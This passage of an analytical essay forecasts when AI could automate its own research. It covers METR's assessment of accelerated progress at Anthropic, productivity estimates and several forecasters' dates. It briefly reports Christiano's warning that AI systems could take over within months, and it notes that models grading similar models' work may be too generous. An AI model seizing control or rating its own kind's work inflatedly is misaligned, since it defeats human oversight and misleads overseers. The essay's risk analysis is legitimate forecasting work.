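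When AI takes over the research therefore matters at least as much as $r$. If that happens four years from now, six years of the forecast remain. Under the table's assumptions, software efficiency would then double about four more times with $r$ at 0.7 and about eleven times with $r$ at 1.2. If it happens nine years from now, there is time for only one doubling at either value of $r$, and a forecaster who expects AGI to need more than that should give low odds even if an explosion is certain to follow.

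## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Until late 2026, almost everything outsiders knew about AI's effect on AI research came from the companies doing the research. They published how much code their models wrote and how much faster their staff felt they were working, but neither figure measures how quickly AI is improving. The best outside estimate so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI. People still directed the research, with AI mostly assisting.

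### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took about two and a half full-time staff. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. According to METR's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, lines of code, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and the history of Anthropic's gains in training efficiency. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff.

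Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether each one depended on redacted material, as many did.

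Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his statement in full. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement more than METR itself thinks ideal.

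Anthropic had incentives both for and against finding that AI greatly speeds up its research. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress, but such a finding also brings the company closer to a threshold at which it has promised stricter safety measures. METR depends on AI companies for access and admits that it could lose some by criticising redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

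### A steeper line

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, a year of progress at the new rate would have taken about 23 months, or between 18 and 34 months across the confidence interval.

This result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Todd had earlier suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one striking result might come from an unusually large, one-off increase in training compute that nobody could sustain.

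The newer internal models are evidence against that explanation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is also confident that training compute did not start growing faster.

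The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR analysed the data in other ways, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR says the estimate may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, in which case part of the acceleration is an artefact. Another possible explanation it gives is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores a poor guide to real progress.

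A third possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. METR warns that the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A developer that starts behind can double its own pace by adopting methods others have already found, even if the world's best AI improves no faster. Because the ten-year forecast covers AI on any computer, the figure of 1.4 for all developers deserves more attention than it has received.

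The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, which are easier to train AI on. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that progress on several measures had sped up around 2024, but cautioned that it may not have sped up on tasks whose results are harder to check. An AI could improve twice as fast at programming and mathematics while its judgement about which research to pursue improved at the old rate. METR therefore limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Models also already answer nearly everything correctly on many of the benchmarks, so further progress is hard to see.

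The figure could also be too low. Some of the growth rates METR examined had risen again very recently, and AECI has at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR's team had not expected to find so much acceleration. They thought a marked speed-up would require a large increase in some other input, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growth in computing. Mowshowitz adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's finding is more persuasive because the team changed their minds after seeing internal data, although outsiders cannot examine most of that data.

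### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR's guess is that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that the rest has other causes. This doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Without AI's contribution, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes progress $2/1.2$, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation gives other answers for other values within METR's uncertainty:

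| Acceleration since October 2025 | AI-driven speed-up if AI caused 50% of it | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.1× | 1.2× |
| 2× | 1.3× | 1.7× |
| 3× | 1.5× | 2.1× |

Anthropic's researchers were already using AI before October 2025, so the speed-up compared with having no AI should be somewhat larger than these figures.

The published argument for 80% rests mostly on ruling out other explanations. As 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises it, a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but none explains why it has lasted so long. METR also found its interviews and staff surveys consistent with AI roughly doubling the pace.

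METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the line became steeper. For this argument to hold, AI's contribution must then have grown as those causes faded, keeping the overall pace high. That could easily have happened, since the models improved enormously over the year, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. A single breakthrough can also have a lasting effect on the pace. Epoch AI linked the acceleration of 2024 to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and Todd was still describing that faster trend two years later. A new training method could have a similar effect even if AI didn't invent it.

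Computing could also matter more than METR's finding suggests. Dean Ball noted that critics of the report attribute Anthropic's gains to faster growth in spending on computing. METR's answer covers only the compute used to train models. Anthropic could have greatly increased the compute it uses for experiments or for running AI agents without changing the trend in training compute. If running more agents caused the acceleration, METR would be right to credit AI, but Anthropic would have to keep buying chips to maintain the acceleration.

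METR looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It is not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and Anthropic redacted much of the analysis. The finding makes an abrupt halt in 2027 less likely, but it covers only one year of a ten-year forecast and does little to settle whether the acceleration can sustain itself.

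### Faster coding and faster progress

Many estimates of AI's effect on research are higher. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees using its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5, they had reported about half that. If the 12-fold gain is real, it may seem odd that progress has only doubled.

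One reason is that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, each working on a large open-source project they knew well. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the design. The programmers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether AI could be used on each task, and the programmers recorded their screens as they worked.

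Programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

Those programmers used AI tools from early 2025, so the trial is weak evidence of how useful AI is now. The technical workers METR surveyed in early 2026 reported gains, and the tools have improved further since then. But the trial still shows that self-reported speedups can be wrong. The programmers thought their tasks had taken 0.8 times as long as usual when they had taken 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

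An error of that size would only reduce a 12-fold gain to an eightfold one. The Anthropic figure has larger problems, because it comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person is not the same as speeding up the whole company. An engineer who writes a tool in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for an experiment to run. People may also count work that wasn't worth a day of their time and that they would never have done without AI.

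### From lines of code to researchers' output

Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. But this share doesn't measure how much faster research has become. Research would be no faster if checking the code took up all the time people saved by not writing it.

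The *amount* of code says more, and Anthropic's had risen eightfold. Thomas Kwa used that figure in a July 2026 analysis for METR to estimate how much more productive the researchers had become. He started from a standard formula in economics, the Cobb–Douglas function. If a researcher's output $Y$ depends on coding $C$ and on all other work $N$, then

$$Y = C^{\beta} N^{1-\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa set it at 50%. In this model people go on dividing their time in the same way however fast they code, so the other work stays constant while the code increases eightfold. Output therefore rises by a factor of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8.

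The answer hardly changes if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other than this formula assumes. Kwa's more general version gives 2.75–2.91. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, the range drops to 2.33–2.66.

The share of the added code that is useful matters more. Kwa warns that AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function. If half of the lines are padding, the real increase in code is fourfold rather than eightfold, and researchers are only twice as productive. Much of the new code may also be barely useful, because people are more willing to ask for something when it takes them almost no effort. If only a quarter of the eightfold output is as valuable as the old code, researchers are 1.4 times as productive. Anthropic has unpublished data that could resolve part of this uncertainty.

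AI progress speeds up less than researchers' output does, because faster researchers still share a limited supply of chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if everyone at Anthropic worked four times as fast, AI progress would run about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood Research doubted that staff were working that fast, and guessed that the actual speed-up of labour at the time was about 1.55 times.

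If the speed of progress is proportional to labour raised to a fixed power, Redwood Research's estimate implies a power of about 0.4. This gives a rough way to compare the claims, though one estimate isn't enough to establish a general rule.

| Estimate | Speed-up of labour | Rough speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess for Claude Mythos | 1.55× | 1.2× |
| Kwa's method, if half the lines are padding | 2× | 1.3× |
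| Kwa's main calculation | 2.8× | 1.5× |
| Fourfold productivity at Anthropic, which Redwood Research doubts | 4× | 1.75× |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12× | 2.7× |

METR's central figures imply an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. On the same curve, that would require labour to run about 3.5 times as fast, which is more than Kwa's method gives for the code merged by mid-2026 but less than a third of what the staff reported in October. Improvements in models between July and October could explain the gap with Kwa's estimate, as could a true acceleration nearer the bottom of METR's range.

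These estimates are more compatible than they appear. A company can merge eight times as much code while its researchers become two or three times as productive and its models improve one and a half times as fast. Using the 12-fold figure as the speed of AI progress leaves out two steps, each of which reduces it.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has a practical reason to measure how much AI is speeding up its research. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take at each level of capability, defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating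 the research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's public estimates have moved towards that threshold during 2026, and METR has repeatedly criticised the support given for them. In May, METR judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do the researchers' work.

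In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

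An estimate of 1.97 is below 2, so the public wording was accurate, but nobody can measure the acceleration precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.1. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

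In the September system card (technical and safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. In early November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has already crossed it.

Her case is strong if the pace before October 2025 is the right comparison. But the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, and METR gives reasons to think Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow. If the company could have sustained a pace 1.3 times faster then, doubling the slow pace would be only a 1.5-fold acceleration over normal progress. The policy's wording is unclear about how to treat a rate the company could have reached but didn't. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the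 coming weeks", including where it stands against the policy.

The exact date when a company's acceleration reaches two matters little to a forecast, because a company with an acceleration of 1.8 is in almost the same position as one with 2.1. Several forecasters shortened their timelines after reading METR's report, whether or not they thought Anthropic had reached two.

### Can AI do the research alone?

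All measurements so far are consistent with AI being a very good assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Anthropic's researchers told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, though they had seen "signs of life" suggesting autonomous contributions might come soon.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, tracks how much of the company's AI research and development has moved from people to Claude. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate whether people or Claude had led it. Models may be too generous when they judge the work of similar models, in which case the index would rise partly because there was more such work to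 misjudge.

The share of the work that Claude does is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would run 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with the tasks that people lead. The work left to people limits the total gain. If Claude led 90% of the work and people did the last 10% at their old speed, research could run at most ten times as fast. This is why forecasts of full automation depend so much on the tasks that AI can't do yet.

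The evidence on those tasks comes from small studies. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two machine-learning papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents managed all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the agents' two sets of results and rejected both.

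Two cases can't show how often agents fail, and researchers may judge rival work on their own question harshly. But the pattern matches what many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected, which is that AI would master experiments before it could judge which ideas are worth pursuing or whether a result supports its conclusion. It also fits METR's finding that progress has sped up on well-specified tasks, which someone has to specify first.

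OpenAI raised its own assessment on 17 November 2026, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, a category in its Preparedness Framework for handling dangerous capabilities. The framework's April 2025 version defines a "High" model as one that helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would.

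A company could reach that threshold with AI only assisting and people still making every important decision. The same version reserves its top level, "Critical", for fully automated AI research. A model would reach that level if it were a superhuman research scientist, or if it let OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. METR's highest plausible figure for the acceleration at Anthropic is threefold, well short of fivefold, and no company has shown an AI system that built its successor alone.

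## What probabilities have been given since 2025?

Since 2025, several forecasters have published dates for AI that can build its own successor, or for a similar milestone. The AI Futures Project has revised its dates most often and explained each revision, so its forecasts are the easiest to trace to evidence. Others expect the same milestones later, or doubt that automated AI research would lead quickly to AGI.

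### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research, passes human level in mid-2027, and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. Its authors included Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the group after leaving OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, whom *Introducing AI 2027* describes as a superforecaster ranked first in a RAND forecasting programme.

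AGI arrives earlier in the scenario than in its authors' median forecasts. Most of them considered 2027 or 2028 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later because they also gave a lot of probability to much later dates. Around that time, Lifland gave AGI by 2027 a 20–25% chance.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind the scenario. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying a report in The Guardian, gives the new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence.

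Within a year, both Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their forecasts back to 2027. The table shows their median dates for two milestones defined earlier, the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
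| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The forecasts behind these medians were very uncertain. In August Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070. If the chance of arrival were the same in every year that began without an automated coder, a median of January 2030 would imply a 90% chance by about the end of 2037. His forecast therefore implied that if AI didn't automate coding soon, it might take decades.

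### How the model turns measurements into a date

In the December model, AI first automates coding and then "research taste", the judgement needed to choose worthwhile experiments. Progress may then accelerate into an intelligence explosion. The model tracks "effective compute", which combines computing power with software efficiency. The team predicts when the automated coder will arrive by estimating how much effective compute it would need and when a company will have that much.

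At first the team set this requirement using METR's time horizons. An AI's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time. In April the dates moved earlier. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explains that METR had released an improved set of tasks and that new models had kept up the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

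A simplified example shows how much each change matters. Suppose the best AI has an 80% horizon of one hour, and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching a three-year horizon takes 12.6 doublings, or 5.8 years at 5.5 months each. Reaching a one-year horizon takes 11 doublings, or 3.7 years at 4 months each. About three-quarters of the difference comes from the shorter doubling time, which METR's data support. The rest comes from the shorter horizon required, which is based on Kokotajlo's judgement of one model. The team's dates are earlier than this example gives, partly because its model lets the doubling time shrink.

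By August, Lifland and colleagues had become dissatisfied with time horizons. They noted that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and that small disagreements about how the trend will curve lead to very different dates. They added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which they preferred, on how much AI speeds up programmers.

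A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so the simplest version of this method assumes that the speed-up *minus 1* grows exponentially. If programmers now work $U_0$ times as fast as they would without AI, an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of $U$, and the excess over 1 doubles every $d$ months, the time remaining is

$$d \times \log_2 \frac{U-1}{U_0-1} \text{ months}.$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. The next table changes one of these estimates at a time.

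| Estimate changed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up is 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| Present speed-up is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | September 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 10 months | Early 2030 |
| Final speed-up is 32 | September 2028 |

The date therefore varies by about 20 months, depending on how much AI is thought to help programmers today. METR thought its figures, 1.04 to 1.2, were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that sometimes forbade it. Staff surveys have the opposite problem, as the last section explained.

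The evidence for the doubling time is weaker. Anthropic's surveys showed the speed-up rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to other researchers who thought growth was slower. Lifland and colleagues argued that exaggeration by staff wouldn't affect the trend unless it was getting worse. But the first excess, 0.25, was so small that even a constant exaggeration would distort the trend. If staff overstated their speed by 20% both times, the true excess rose 56-fold instead of twelvefold, from a much lower start.

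The speed-up, time-horizon and revenue methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. Once AI has automated coding, the model's dates depend mainly on research taste. Faster coding lets a company run experiments sooner, and better taste lets it learn more from each one, so effective compute grows faster, which improves taste further. The August version also required a new training run before a company could benefit from better software, which made very sudden explosions less likely.

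### Why the dates moved to 2027

The November update responded mainly to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even under Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%. The effect put actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In December 2025 the team had moved its dates later because it expected only modest speed-ups before full automation, an expectation that METR's finding undermined.

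All of the team's forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also put the chance of "top-expert-dominating AI" before 2028 at 35–65%. Such AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

The team tried several ways of dating the superhuman AI researcher.

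| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on the capabilities index helps research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simplified model, assuming better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
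| The full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Some of these methods are conservative, since extending a trend in a straight line leaves out any further acceleration caused by AI. But most of them use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent. If part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with competitors, as METR thought possible, several of the dates are too early.

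The February 2027 date needs particular caution. The team got it by keeping the August model and discarding every simulated future in which AI's speed-up didn't match METR's estimate. This is a sensible way to learn from surprising data if the model is basically right and only its inputs were uncertain, but the few runs that match may do so for the wrong reasons if the model's structure is wrong. The team looked for the cause of its error but reached no strong conclusion.

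In the median remaining run, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's judgement that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important work, although many human researchers can't either. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates became later, because the runs that met this requirement had slower growth.

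At the low end of METR's range, the AI-driven speed-up was only about 1.2, no higher than the figure the team tried for May. The November forecast is a reasonable reading of METR's central estimate, but giving more weight to the lower end implies less than even odds for 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

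### Clark's 60% by the end of 2028

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reached a similar date six months before METR's report. In May 2026, in issue 455 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he gave a chance of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He didn't expect this in 2026, but thought somebody might demonstrate it within a year or two with a model smaller than the best ones, which cost far more and take many people to build.

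Clark argued from public evidence, much of it from tests of skills that AI researchers use.

| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench) | 2%, late 2023 | 93.9%, Claude Mythos Preview |
| Reproducing a paper's results from its code (CORE-Bench) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| Competing in machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
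| Speeding up the code that trains a small language model | 2.9 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |

For comparison, a person needs four to eight hours to make that training code four times as fast. Clark also pointed to AI agents that manage other agents, and to an Anthropic experiment in which a group of agents beat a human-designed method on a safety research problem. That experiment was small, and its methods had not carried over to a production model.

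In PostTrainBench, the test most similar to an AI building its own successor, AI systems try to improve a small language model through further training. The models trained by the best systems scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by professional researchers. In spring 2026, AI was already useful for this work but clearly worse than people.

Clark acknowledged that every benchmark has flaws and relied on the overall trend. His main argument for extrapolating from these tasks to the whole job was that AI research rarely needs brilliant ideas. Researchers occasionally invent something like the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but mostly they enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. He argued that an uncreative AI could do this too, though it would make slower progress than one with original ideas.

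This is a good argument that AI can automate most of the *engineering*. It gives less support for the full event, because somebody has to decide which repairs and experiments should get the limited computing power. Clark himself thought it unclear how much of research AI could automate, and he had only early signs of creativity. One was a project that applied a Gemini model to about 700 open mathematical problems and produced 13 solutions, one of them of some interest.

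That evidence soon became stronger. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But computers can check mathematical proofs, and Clark had already warned that mathematics might be an unusually easy field for AI to contribute to. The result removes much of the doubt about whether AI can find original ideas, but it provides little evidence that AI can judge ideas that take slow, expensive experiments to test.

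### Company goals

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a goal, though people often list it among forecasts. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it in October 2025, he said the company might fail completely, according to HotNews.ro. A company may set an ambitious goal to motivate staff and investors, even if it thinks it has only a one-in-three chance of success.

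The goal is still evidence of what OpenAI will spend money on. OpenAI also set an earlier goal, an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and announced that month that it had succeeded by its own measurements. But an intern does well-defined tasks that people have chosen, so meeting that goal on time is weak evidence that AI will be choosing the tasks 18 months later.

Anthropic went further and predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it were more precise and considered it unlikely to come true. Redwood Research later moved towards shorter timelines as well. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that three AI releases in a row had exceeded its author's expectations, and that AI could complete very large programming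 tasks when the results were easy to check.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, gave the most alarming forecast of November 2026 in his three Hinton lectures and an interview with Patel. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano said that AI was on course for very rapid progress and that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. He called for a pause until alignment and security had improved a lot. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him, speaking in a personal capacity, as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government.

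Christiano's phrase could mean 5% or 30%. A disaster could also happen without AGI, since people could misuse an AI that is dangerous in only one field, and a system that can't match people at everything might still do enormous damage. The warning suggests that he gives RSI substantial odds in the near future, but any ten-year probability drawn from it would be the reader's own estimate.

Mother Jones calls such short timelines outliers. It reports that even among people who fear an AI takeover, most think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

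### Would automated research lead to AGI?

The most direct reply to the November update was *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* by Karthik Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. Tadepalli points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, but not how quickly an automated researcher would lead to AI that beats top experts at everything. People with long timelines usually doubt this second step, for example because AI would need data from fields outside AI research, so METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but hasn't examined it closely.

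This step has a large effect on the forecast. If a superhuman AI researcher has a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and top-expert-dominating AI has a 50% chance, then about 71% of the time that the first arrives, the second must follow before the year ends. Someone who accepted the 70% but gave the second step only a 10% chance of happening that quickly would put top-expert-dominating AI in 2027 at 7%. (The 70% and 10% are invented.) Over ten years the objection is much weaker, because there would be time to collect the missing data, and automated researchers could look for methods that need less of it.

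Tadepalli also considers growth in computing power for experiments, which METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule out, a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration.

Naam repeated his own doubts on 21 November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the benchmark trends predict.

Even the AI Futures Project's own assumptions can give later dates. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa published a simplified, eight-parameter version of its model, which, as METR summarises it, predicts "99% AI R&D automation" in about 2032. The 99% is the share of the work automated, not a probability. If people still did the last 1% at their old speed, research could run up to 100 times as fast, so 99% automation is very close to full automation for most purposes.

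### Reliability, computing and new ideas

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He based this partly on self-driving cars, where an impressive demonstration came many years before a dependable product. By December, after trying new coding agents, he was writing that programming was being "dramatically refactored", according to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C*. His tone had changed strikingly in two months, but he was writing about programming and didn't give a new date for AGI. If ten years is his median, he gives AGI an even chance of arriving by late 2035, which isn't a very slow forecast.

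The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the AI 2027 scenario a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro. He has argued for years that neural networks learn statistical patterns without reasoning reliably, so they make unpredictable mistakes. If an AI completes each step of a research project correctly 86% of the time, as OpenAI's models did on the company's shortest research tasks, it has only a 5% chance of getting 20 steps in a row right.

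However, researchers also make mistakes and then correct them. If the AI notices each failure and can make one more independent attempt, its success rate per step rises to 98%, and its chance of completing all 20 steps rises to 67%. Unreliability is therefore a serious obstacle where errors are hard to detect, as when a badly designed experiment gives a plausible result, but a much smaller one where a test fails immediately. Marcus's argument supports low odds of full automation in 2027 better than it supports low odds over ten years.

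Ord expects progress to slow because scaling up the computing behind it is becoming too expensive. Much of the improvement in recent models came from reinforcement learning and from letting them spend longer on each answer. In 2025 he estimated from OpenAI's charts that matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Companies could increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their costs, but each further tenfold increase now means paying for a far larger training run. The limits on money and electricity described earlier support Ord's view for the early 2030s. METR's report is evidence that a slowdown has not already begun, at least at Anthropic.

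Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence at any scale. He argues that predicting text doesn't teach a system how the physical world behaves or let it plan by imagining the results of its actions, and that AI will need a different design to do these things. This is an objection to one method, so it doesn't imply a date for AGI. The objection would also matter less if language models became good enough at research to help find the new design. If people contributed little to that work, the result would still be AGI through self-improvement.

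The risk researcher Malcolm Murray told The Guardian that many forecasters had lengthened their timelines during 2025 after seeing how uneven AI's abilities were. He expected "enormous inertia" in the real world to delay complete social change. Such inertia can delay AI's effects on jobs and institutions for years without preventing a company from building AGI.

### Which forecasts are compatible?

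The table lists the main forecasts that have a date. Those from November 2026 reflect METR's report, and the others predate it.

| Forecast | Event | By | Probability | Assumes no deliberate slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | Over 50% | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | End of 2027 | 35–65% | Yes |
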